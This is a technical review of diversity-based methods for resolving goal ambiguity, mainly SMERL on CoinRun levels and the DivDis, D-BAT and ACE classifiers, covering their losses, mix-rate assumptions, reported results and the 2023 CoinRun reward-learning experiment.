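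With one code for each policy, SMERL gives this pair a bonus. The routes share only their first and last cells, and each of the other cells identifies the policy's code and earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, A earns about 2.1 from three such cells and C earns about 3.5 from five. A coin-seeker and a right-mover that both walked along the bottom row would earn no bonus.

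Suppose instead that the coin is equally likely to be in any of the nine cells other than the start. A passes through four of these cells and C through six. They share only the bottom-right cell, so together they cover all $4 + 6 - 1 = 9$ cells.

| Policy | Test coins collected |
|---|---|
| A on every level | 4 of 9 |
| C on every level | 6 of 9 |
| Better of A and C, chosen separately for each level | 9 of 9 |
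| A true coin-seeker on every level | 9 of 9 |

The pair gets a perfect score although neither policy seeks the coin. C reaches every cell in the top row by a shortest path, and A does the same in the bottom row. The better of the two therefore always gets the coin as quickly as a perfect coin-seeker would, so timing would not reveal the difference either.

A perfect score of this kind shows that, on every level, at least one policy in the set reaches the coin, and that one trial per policy is enough to find it. This could be useful to somebody who can run the trials. But each trial uses the reward from the test level, which a coin-seeking policy should not need. The score also cannot show that any policy's route depends on the coin.

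Larger sets make the effect stronger. If each of $K$ policies happened to collect the coin on a fraction $p$ of levels, and their successes were independent, the best of them would collect it on a fraction

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is one half and there are five policies, this comes to 97%. The true figure would be lower because real policies would tend to miss the same coins, but a high best-of-five score would still be weak evidence of coin-seeking.

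It is fairer to choose one policy and keep it for all the test levels. In the grid, the better single policy would then score 6 of 9. Even then, a high score would not prove that a policy seeks the coin, because a policy can zigzag between the rows on its way to the right, going up, right, down, right, and so on. It reaches the bottom-right corner in 8 steps after passing through every cell except the top right. It earns about 4% less than A in training, so SMERL would accept it too, and it collects 8 of the 9 test coins without seeking any of them.

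Making the coin invisible would identify a coin-seeker here, since only a coin-seeker would do worse, while A, C and the zigzag policy would do as well as before. Moving the coin partway through an episode would also work.

### Comparing policies on shifted levels

The argument so far assumes that the algorithm measures diversity on fixed-coin levels. It could instead use unlabelled pictures from random-coin levels. Suppose the coin is behind the character in one of these pictures. A right-mover will probably go right and a coin-seeker will go left. One could reward this difference with a term such as

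$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim U}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, 1)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, 2)\big)\right],$$

where $U$ is the set of unlabelled pictures and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. The term is zero for two right-movers and positive for a right-mover and a coin-seeker, so it rewards the distinction that SMERL's bonus misses. Lee and colleagues do something similar for classifiers.

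But many useless policies would also earn this reward. For example, a policy might behave normally when the coin is at the end of the level and jump on the spot when the coin is anywhere else. It would get every coin in training and disagree with the right-mover in almost every shifted picture. SMERL's near-optimality condition would normally exclude such a policy, but checking that condition on random-coin levels requires the reward from those levels.

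A person could do some of the checking instead. *Diversity is All You Need* suggests having people choose among learned skills, and an overseer who watched five policies on a few random-coin levels could easily spot one that turned back for the coin. This would work only if diversification had produced such a policy. It might sometimes do so by accident, even with diversity measured only on fixed-coin levels. A policy pushed onto an indirect route has to know when to come down at the end, and the coin is a convenient landmark. This is speculative, but it is a reason to run the experiment rather than assume the method must fail.

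Another approach is to vary what each policy can observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) trains one network on many subsets of the input features, each a guess about what causes an expert's actions, and then uses targeted interventions to find the correct subset. *ReCCoVER* (2022) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It trains policies on different feature subsets and sets features to fixed values to break the correlations between them, which exposes policies that relied on a misleading correlation.

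Giving policies different observations avoids the problem of identical behaviour, since two policies can differ in their inputs even if they act alike in training. This fits Maze I well, where one policy could observe the cheese and another only its own position. It is harder to apply to CoinRun because a policy can move right without observing either the coin or the wall, so letting it see the coin does not make it use that information. Hiding the coin rules out coin-seeking, but there is no equally simple way to guarantee it.

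Diversity may also help if the agent can keep training with rewards after the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) found that exploration methods with explicit diversity or added randomness learned the first task more slowly but adapted most efficiently to the second. In CoinRun, the agent would need rewards on levels with randomly placed coins. Those rewards would resolve the ambiguity on their own, but diverse training might reduce the number of levels needed.

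### Diverse rewards instead of diverse policies

Diversification can also search for several reward functions, an approach Armstrong and colleagues took in 2023. It faces the same obstacle on fixed-coin levels, because $R$ and $R'$ are equal there. Its advantages appear on shifted levels, where $R$ and $R'$ can be told apart without playing the game. For a picture of the character touching a coin in mid-level, $R$ gives 1 and $R'$ gives 0. A reward function only needs to recognize success, and ordinary training can then teach a policy to achieve it.

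Searching over reward functions also avoids counting different routes to the same goal as separate hypotheses. The small grid has 16 routes to the bottom-right corner that never step left, and all of them earn within 4% of the best return. A set of five policies could consist entirely of these routes, whereas a list of reward functions would need only one entry for them.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that diversity should come from uncertainty about the reward. They criticize diversity bonuses because these can rank a varied policy with low reward above a less varied one with higher reward. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. Its main version samples several actions and scores the best of them under each reward function.

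To see what this would do in CoinRun, treat a random-coin level as a single choice between going to the coin and going to the end. Give $R$ and $R'$ a probability of one half each, and let $q$ be the probability that the policy chooses the coin. With two sampled choices, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-q^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + q(1-q).$$

This score is highest when $q$ is one half, so the best policy pursues both goals equally often. On a fixed-coin level, either choice earns both rewards, so the score is 1 for every $q$ and there is no incentive for diversity. ROSA also needs the distribution over rewards as an input, so it could turn $R$ and $R'$ into varied behaviour only if somebody supplied them first. GX-Chen and colleagues developed ROSA for one-step choices, such as a language model's answer to a prompt, so applying it to a full CoinRun episode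 would require an extension.

Searching over reward functions makes the alternatives easier to inspect, but the resulting set may also leave out the intended one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use, but they may not. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example in a small grid, where a learned reward that works in the original environment could fail completely after the environment changes.

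### No published CoinRun test

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a SMERL-type method on fixed-coin levels and tests it on random-coin levels, or a comparable experiment on Maze I. The 2023 experiment by Armstrong and colleagues diversified reward functions, not policies. Brown and Young trained their agents one policy at a time with a standard algorithm.

Several related methods have been run on Procgen games, but not to test whether they find the coin-seeking policy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) introduced LEEP, which scored higher than a standard algorithm on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) tested a method that chose between candidate value functions during play and solved 79% of new mazes after training on 1,000. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reported results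 for every Procgen game, with notable gains on Maze, Heist and Jumper. These experiments used new levels from the standard games, and on standard CoinRun levels a policy that heads right regardless of the coin can get a perfect score.

A fairly simple direct test would be to train SMERL with five codes on fixed-coin levels, then run every code on the same random-coin levels, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible. Researchers could also score each code by how often it reaches the right-hand end, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the proxy reward in their mazes without training on it. A coin-seeking code would collect the coin much more often when it was visible. If all five codes collected it about equally often either way, the diversity bonus would have produced only different routes.

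## How does disagreement on unlabelled data separate two explanations, and when does it fail?

A useful diversity term has to compare hypotheses on inputs where the goals lead to different behaviour. Three methods for training classifiers, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, do this with different losses, which are the numbers that training reduces. Each loss depends on an assumption about how often the two explanations differ, and the methods work much worse when that assumption is wrong.

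In the stacked images from the first section, for example, the training set pairs zeros with cars (label 0) and ones with trucks (label 1). The unlabelled images also include zeros with trucks and ones with cars. The concepts "digit" and "vehicle" both fit every training label, but they give different labels to the mismatched images.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the share of such images the *mix rate*. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is

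$$r = P\big(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a random unlabelled input. If half of the unlabelled images are mismatched, the mix rate is 0.5. If none are, the mix rate is 0 and the unlabelled images are no help, just as more fixed-coin levels are no help in CoinRun. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) has a similar result for methods that learn from several labelled environments. If the misleading cue does not vary distinguishably between the environments, even unlimited data may not identify the right feature.

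### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis is the method that Lee and colleagues built on their two stages of diversification and disambiguation. It trains one network with two or more heads, which are final layers that share the rest of the network but make their own predictions. At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of labelled images and a batch of unlabelled ones. Every head has to predict the labels of the first batch. On the second batch, the algorithm reduces the mutual information between the heads:

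$$L_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images to which head 1 gives label $a$ and head 2 gives label $b$, estimated from the heads' probabilities, and $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. The sum is zero if the two predictions are statistically independent, meaning that one head's label for an image doesn't help predict the other's.

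The full loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(h_i, h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is head $i$ and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each part. The last part keeps each head's overall proportion of labels close to a chosen value, usually the proportion in the training data. Without it, a head could give every unlabelled image the same label. Its predictions would then be independent of any other head's, and useless.

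It may seem simpler to reward disagreement directly. Lee and colleagues object that a head could then reverse another head's prediction on every unlabelled image, which is total disagreement based on the same feature. Mutual information penalizes this. If each head gives each label half the time and the two heads disagree on a share $d$ of the images, then

$$L_{\text{MI}} = \log 2 + d\log d + (1-d)\log(1-d).$$

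This is about 0.69 when the two heads are identical ($d = 0$) or opposite ($d = 1$), and zero when they disagree on exactly half of the images.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training images, the background always matches the bird. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-network ensemble. Giving the ensemble the same disambiguation stage raised its score only to 36.0%, because choosing between two networks that both rely on the background achieves very little. Most of the gain therefore came from diversification.

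For disambiguation, the algorithm requests labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, though one was enough for the digit and vehicle images. Comparing two heads matters because a single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which inputs need labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a misleading cue can be confident and wrong on the images that would expose the mistake.

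### D-BAT: disagreement everywhere

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), which trains separate networks one after another. The first network, $h_1$, trains in the ordinary way. The second, $h_2$, has to fit the same labels while reducing this agreement term, averaged over the unlabelled images:

$$A(x) = -\log\Big(p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x) + p_1(1 \mid x)\,p_2(0 \mid x)\Big)$$

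The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own prediction. Suppose $h_1$ gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. If $h_2$ does too, the expression equals 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If $h_2$ gives label 1 a probability of only 0.1, the expression equals 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to fitting the training labels.

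The idea behind D-BAT is to prepare for the worst case. Nobody knows the true labels $h^*$ of the unlabelled images, but the true labelling rule is one of the rules that fit the training data. The error of $h_1$ therefore cannot be larger than its greatest possible disagreement with any such rule:

$$\text{error}(h_1, h^*) \le \max_{h_2 \text{ fits training}} \text{disagreement}(h_1, h_2)$$

D-BAT searches for the $h_2$ on the right-hand side. If $h_1$ has learned the wrong feature, this search should turn up an alternative.

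Pagliardini and colleagues prove that it does in a simple case. Suppose there are two binary features, $c$ and $s$, which both equal the label in training, and $h_1$ uses only $c$. The unlabelled data contain only the mismatched combinations:

| Input $(c,s)$ | Where it occurs | Label from $h_1$ | Label that D-BAT wants from $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Training | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | Training | 1 | 1 |
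| (1,0) | Unlabelled | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | Unlabelled | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals $s$ in every row, so $h_2$ has learned the other feature. The proof requires the features to conflict on every unlabelled input, which means a mix rate of 1.

D-BAT also needs a first hypothesis, $h_1$, that relies on a single feature. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both networks at once was unstable and tended to produce more complicated solutions. Training them one after the other works well when one feature is much simpler than the other, because $h_1$ learns the simple feature. Daniels and colleagues point out that when neither feature is much simpler, $h_1$ may learn a blend of the two. A second network can then disagree with $h_1$ without learning either feature properly.

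### ACE: disagreement on a few inputs

Daniels and colleagues wanted a loss that lets the heads agree on most of the unlabelled data. In their version of ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, the user supplies a lower bound on the mix rate. The loss then requires only that much disagreement, on the inputs where the heads already differ most.

With two heads there are two patterns of disagreement. In pattern (0,1), head 1 predicts 0 and head 2 predicts 1, and in pattern (1,0) it is the other way round. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled images and the lower bound is 0.1. By default ACE divides the bound equally, so each pattern gets $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ images. A training step then goes as follows:

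1. For every image, the algorithm calculates the probability of pattern (0,1), which is $p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x)$, and likewise the probability of pattern (1,0).
2. It selects the five images with the highest probability of (0,1), and the five with the highest probability of (1,0).
3. It trains the heads on the selected images as though those patterns were the correct labels. The other images, normally 90 of them, do not affect the disagreement loss.
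4. It repeats the calculation with the updated heads, which may lead to a different selection.

If $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$ are the two selected sets, the disagreement loss is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{x \in T_{01}}\big[-\log p_1(0 \mid x) - \log p_2(1 \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{x \in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(1 \mid x) - \log p_2(0 \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose head 1 gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 for one image, and head 2 gives it 0.6. The probability of pattern (0,1) is then $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, compared with 0.12 for (1,0). If 0.42 is among the five highest scores, training pushes head 1's probability closer to 0 and head 2's closer to 1.

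ACE starts with the small differences that two heads have by chance and enlarges them. In a favourable case, the images on which the heads differ most are zeros with trucks and ones with cars, and training the heads to disagree on ten of them makes one classify by digit and the other by vehicle. The heads can then apply those concepts to the remaining images. Training each head to give definite labels also tends to move the boundary between its two labels into regions with few images. This helps if, as Daniels and colleagues assume, the concepts people use correspond to well-separated clusters.

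An early mistake could reinforce itself, because the algorithm trains the heads on labels it has guessed. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes this problem in other methods that train on guessed labels, where misleading correlations produce wrong labels and the errors spread. ACE reduces the risk by starting the bound at zero and raising it gradually. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE with a bound of 0.5 did substantially worse at low mix rates without this schedule, and that it depended less on the schedule with a bound of 0.1.

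The equal division between patterns can also be wrong. In one dataset used by Daniels and colleagues, photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, one pattern made up 49% of the unlabelled images and the other only 1%. Dividing a bound of 0.1 equally would require 5% of each. For unbalanced data, they therefore used a variant that selects the images where disagreement in either direction is most likely. The variant did better on the three unbalanced datasets and worse on the three balanced ones, so the user needs some idea of the balance as well as the mix rate.

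### Why each loss suits a different mix rate

Each of these losses should be as low as possible for the right answer. If one head has learned "digit" perfectly and the other has learned "vehicle" perfectly, no other pair of heads should have a lower loss. Daniels and colleagues call a loss with this property *proper*, a term from the theory of scoring forecasts, and work out when each of the three losses has it.

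For DivDis, the lowest possible value of the mutual information is zero, which requires independent predictions. If the two true concepts are independent, they disagree on a share

$$r^* = P(C_1{=}0)\,P(C_2{=}1) + P(C_1{=}1)\,P(C_2{=}0)$$

of the inputs. This comes to 0.5 when each concept gives each label half the time. Conversely, two binary concepts with a mix rate of $r^*$ must be independent, so the loss is proper at that mix rate and at no other. If the mix rate is really 0.1 and the labels are balanced, the formula from earlier gives the correct pair a penalty of about 0.37. The heads could reduce it to zero by also disagreeing on another 40% of the images, all of which would be images where the concepts agree.

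D-BAT's agreement term is zero on an image only if the networks give it different labels with certainty. The average over all images is therefore zero only if the networks disagree on every image, and the true concepts do this only at a mix rate of 1. At any lower mix rate, the true concepts agree on some images, and the penalty on those images grows without limit as the predictions become more certain.

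ACE's loss is zero if both heads are certain of the assigned labels on the selected images. Suppose digit and vehicle show pattern (0,1) on eight of the 100 images and pattern (1,0) on another eight. A correct pair of heads ranks those images highest for each pattern, so ACE selects five from each group, and all ten match their assigned labels. If only three images showed pattern (0,1), ACE would have to select two others as well, and would penalize the correct heads for labelling those two correctly. The loss is therefore proper when the true share of each pattern is at least as large as the share ACE requires.

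| Method | What the loss demands | Mix rate at which the true concepts satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent predictions | 0.5, if the labels are balanced |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every input | 1 |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on the top-ranked inputs | Any at or above the assumed bound, if each pattern is common enough |

This is an advantage for ACE, but a proper loss can still give a perfect score to wrong answers. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training, with no diversity term, is also proper, yet two identical "digit" classifiers fit the training labels as well as the correct pair does. ACE rules out identical heads, but any two heads that fit the labels and disagree confidently on enough images of each pattern also get a loss of zero. If the mix rate is 0.5 and the bound is 0.1, the loss requires only ten of the 50 disagreements among 100 images, and the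 network's inductive bias determines the rest.

The result also assumes that ACE ranks the whole dataset at once, but in practice it ranks one batch at a time. The image experiments used batches of 64 unlabelled images, so a bound of 0.1 comes to three images per pattern. If each pattern made up 5% of the data, about 37% of random batches would contain fewer than three images of a given pattern, and the algorithm would have to force disagreement on some other image. Setting the bound somewhat below the true mix rate therefore seems wise.

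An improper loss can still be useful, particularly if its weight is small. Pagliardini and colleagues used D-BAT on images of digits stacked with clothing. The digits in the unlabelled images were random, so the mix rate was about 0.5. The better of the two networks labelled the clothing correctly 94.8% of the time, against 52.9% with ordinary training. With cars and trucks, the figures were 73.3% and 50.0%.

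### When rewards are rare

The classifier datasets have plenty of examples of each label. Rewards in a game are usually much rarer, which changes the arithmetic. As an illustration, with invented figures that are not the settings of the 2023 CoinRun experiment, suppose that each of two rewards fires on 2% of the unlabelled frames. The rewards can differ only on frames where at least one of them fires. So the mix rate is at most

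$$0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04,$$

and it is lower if they sometimes fire together.

A bound of 0.1 is already too high. In 100 frames, ACE would force ten disagreements, five of each pattern, when at most two of each exist. At least six of the ten guessed labels would be wrong, even if the heads had learned both rewards perfectly before that step.

Lowering the bound to 0.04 solves this only if the batches are large enough. With a batch of 64 frames, ACE would select one frame per pattern, since $64 \times 0.02 = 1.28$ and the algorithm rounds down. With a bound of 0.03, it would select none, and the loss would no longer encourage disagreement. Collecting unlabelled frames in which a reward is more likely to occur would also help, but that requires first knowing roughly which frames those are.

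D-BAT looks even less suitable here, since it requires disagreement on all 100 frames. DivDis does better than its usual figure of 0.5 suggests. Two independent rewards that each fire on 2% of frames would differ on $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 3.92\%$ of them, close to the 4% for two that never fire together, so the correct pair would get a penalty of almost zero. But training would push only weakly towards that pair, because two identical heads would get a penalty of only 0.10, compared with 0.69 when the labels are balanced. A head that never fired on the unlabelled frames would also have zero mutual information with the other head, so preventing that outcome would depend largely on the regularizing term.

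### How much the unlabelled data and the network matter

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and D-BAT by training small networks on the digit and vehicle images. They changed only the mix rate, the proportion of mismatched images in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the weight of the diversity term or the number of hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy.

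A simpler task in the same paper shows the mechanism. The inputs are points in a square, and the correct classifier divides them with a vertical line, but the first hypothesis has learned a horizontal one. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second hypothesis is the vertical line. A version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses in turn instead learns a diagonal, which disagrees with the horizontal line on half of the points, as independence requires. At a mix rate of 0.5, the DivDis version learns the vertical line, while D-BAT's line rotates past vertical to increase disagreement.

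Benoit and colleagues then compared network designs and methods of pretraining, which is earlier training on other images. They used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects in different visual styles. Replacing the best model with the second-best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No model was best on both datasets, and the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did badly in every case. All these comparisons used the best hypothesis each method had found, so better disambiguation could not have recovered the lost accuracy.

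The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and built two unlabelled sets. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image network. With the other set, it reached 55.4% using the fully connected network and 77.0% using ResNet18. Each network tends to learn a different first hypothesis, and D-BAT works well only if the unlabelled data contradict that hypothesis.

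Training more hypotheses does not appear to solve these problems, since Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement beyond two. With the second-best models on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two, three, four and five hypotheses. DivDis scored 49.4% with two and 48.4% with five, and did worse with much larger numbers, such as 64.

They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose there are two unlabelled inputs and the correct label for both is 0. Three hypotheses might label them (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Any two of these agree on at most one input, so the set is diverse, but no hypothesis gets more than one label right. In general, a set of $2n - 1$ diverse hypotheses for $n$ inputs may contain none that beats random guessing. When two hypotheses are enough in practice, it is because the network is already biased towards features that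 people find meaningful.

The finding about the number of heads may be specific to those datasets, especially Waterbirds-CC, which researchers deliberately built around two competing concepts. Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on collages with four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In training, any of the four was enough to predict the label. With four heads, DivDis reached 75.1% accuracy on the house number and 66.1% on the clothing, compared with 66.5% and 62.5% with two heads. Extra heads can therefore help when there are more features to find. But even with four heads, accuracy on the photographs was only 53.4%, where guessing gives 50% and a network trained directly on that part reached 68.7%. This is relevant to CoinRun, which has more candidate goals than the coin and the right-hand end.

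### What the 2025 ACE experiments found

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets in which two concepts fitted every training label. The datasets were clusters of points on a plane, digits with clothing, digits with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC, the celebrity photographs, where hair colour matched gender, and a set of sentence pairs. The sentence pairs were labelled by whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the misleading cue was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds per configuration. They did not test ACE on CoinRun or any other reinforcement learning task, and the 2023 CoinRun experiment used an earlier, unpublished algorithm.

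The results mostly followed the theory. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did better than the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but performed poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a mix rate of 1. D-BAT's median accuracy was low throughout, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets where neither concept is much simpler than the other.

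These scores measure whether the two heads learned the two concepts. The researchers used test labels to match each head to a concept, so the scores do not include any mistakes a person might make in choosing between the heads.

They also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where about 5% of the training images have a mismatched background and the labels therefore contain some evidence about which concept is right. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs:

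| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The worst-group scores of ACE with a bound of 0.5 and DivDis overlap within their spread, so they are not evidence that ACE recognizes birds better. The difference is clearer in the background column, where ACE leads by nearly 18 points. ACE separated the two concepts more cleanly, even though its better head was about as good as DivDis's. The choice of bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was only slightly higher than that of ordinary training, and the spread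 was large.

The other methods have done better on Waterbirds in other studies. Lee and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy of 81.0% to 85.6% for DivDis, depending on how they tuned it, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT. Both groups tuned on labelled validation data, and Pagliardini and colleagues chose a disagreement weight of 0.0001 for D-BAT, whereas Daniels and colleagues used 0.15. Tuning may therefore explain much of the gap. Aligned AI partly funded the ACE study and employed several of its authors, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

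Daniels and colleagues had good reason to tune without labels from the shifted data, since a designer facing a real distribution shift may not have any. They chose their settings by the combined loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled data, and for ACE this loss tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. The loss on labelled data alone was misleading, because a head that relies entirely on the wrong concept can fit those labels perfectly. They also tested ACE on detecting tampered measurements, where it beat DivDis but not the best existing method.

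Choosing the bound is the main practical difficulty. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the validation loss. If the bound is below the true mix rate, the heads can satisfy it by separating the real concepts. Above that rate, they have to disagree on images where the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. This method gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderate one on the photographs. It takes many training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that their threshold for a noticeable rise was somewhat ad hoc. They chose it knowing the true mix rates and test results.

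### Disagreeing about the wrong thing

Even with a perfect estimate of the mix rate, the heads may disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the training labels. Daniels and colleagues list this among ACE's fundamental limitations. For example, if the unlabelled images were slightly darker than the training images, one head could learn the digit and the other could learn "the digit in bright images, and its reverse in dark ones", without either learning the vehicle.

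Pagliardini and colleagues report the same limitation in D-BAT, which fails to find different features when it is easier to tell training images from unlabelled ones than to learn those features. In a related result, D-BAT's accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other categories, such as frogs and cats, instead of vehicles. A similar change lowered accuracy on the clothing images by only about six points. They also found that larger networks needed a smaller disagreement weight, partly, they suggest, because large networks find such shortcuts easily.

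This could be a serious problem in CoinRun, because any frame with the coin in mid-level is recognizably different from the training data. A reward hypothesis could disagree with $R'$ based on that difference, like the policy in the previous section that jumps on the spot whenever the coin has moved.

Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques that make a network represent training and unlabelled inputs more similarly, which would make it harder to tell the two kinds of input apart. If applied too strongly, these techniques might also remove information about the coin's position, which a coin-seeking hypothesis needs.

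## What did the 2023 CoinRun experiment do and report?

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used an unpublished version of ACE to learn two reward functions for CoinRun. A person chose one of them, and an agent trained on it collected 71.70% of the coins on levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent.

### Where concept extrapolation came from

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from before the CoinRun experiment, Armstrong discusses what he calls *model splintering*, which happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down in a new setting. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept across the break. Physicists did this with energy, which has a slightly different meaning in relativity than it had before. A concept can also have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led both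 to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel. In CoinRun, one goal similarly splits into two successors, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", when the coin moves.

Armstrong had worked on a mathematical theory of splintering, but found he could easily build toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. The examples that failed mostly had too many options and too large a penalty for choosing badly. He concluded that how hard it is to extrapolate human values was much more an experimental question than a theoretical one, and his company, Aligned AI, began with image classifiers.

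One of the first tasks used pairs of handwritten digits, with a zero above a zero labelled "zero" and a one above a one labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other details. Armstrong concluded that the unlabelled images determine which of these distinctions matter. The top and bottom digits are the useful features if the images include zeros above ones, but other features become useful if the images mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another. On this view, choosing to look for exactly two classifiers is a human judgement.

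This helps explain why two hypotheses might seem enough for CoinRun. Random-coin levels don't separate "be at the wall" from "move right", so a method that relies on those levels has no basis for returning the two as separate goals.

Aligned AI also released a public test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image in its HappyFaces dataset shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the text, and can then request a human label for an image in which the expression and text conflict.

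The score is the two classifiers' average accuracy on equal numbers of each combination of text and expression. If both classifiers identified the text perfectly and ignored the expressions, they would get 100% on the text and 50% on the expressions, so only scores above the 75% average are informative. Aligned AI reported 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, using a method it had not yet published.

### From fixed coins to two rewards

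Armstrong and colleagues first trained on fixed-coin CoinRun levels, which supplied the labelled data. The reward functions they wanted to learn took two successive frames and the action between them as input. These are the inputs of $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, with pictures in place of full game states. Using two frames makes sense because the reward depends on the character reaching something, and one frame may not show that clearly.

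The next step was to explore 50 random-coin levels without any reward. The character moved mainly to the right, and the researchers saved the first 50 steps from each level. That gives at most

$$50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$$

unlabelled steps. Each level has one coin, so at most 50 of those steps could show the character getting it.

Moving right is a sensible way to explore, but it builds in some knowledge of the game. A character moving at random might rarely get far enough to touch a coin or reach the end, and the two rewards differ only then. A reader of the HappyFaces post argued that using such knowledge would be cheating on a test of general ability, but that he would expect a company to use it in a real safety product.

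ACE then used the labelled and unlabelled steps to learn two reward functions. Sorting the unlabelled steps correctly would not have been enough to identify them. Fixed-coin levels show that reaching the coin and the end together earns a reward and that doing neither earns nothing. They provide no label for doing only one, which leaves four possible reward functions:

| Reward function | Gets a coin in mid-level | Reaches the end without the coin |
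|---|---|---|
| $R$, get the coin | 1 | 0 |
| $R'$, reach the end | 0 | 1 |
| Both at once | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 |

Two hypotheses that must disagree about both new events could be either $R$ and $R'$ or "both at once" and "either one". The second pair disagrees in only one direction, because "either one" gives the higher reward whenever they disagree. By default, the 2025 loss requires disagreement in both directions, which rules out the second pair and leaves $R$ and $R'$. Armstrong and colleagues obtained $R$ and $R'$ in 2023 but did not publish the loss that produced them.

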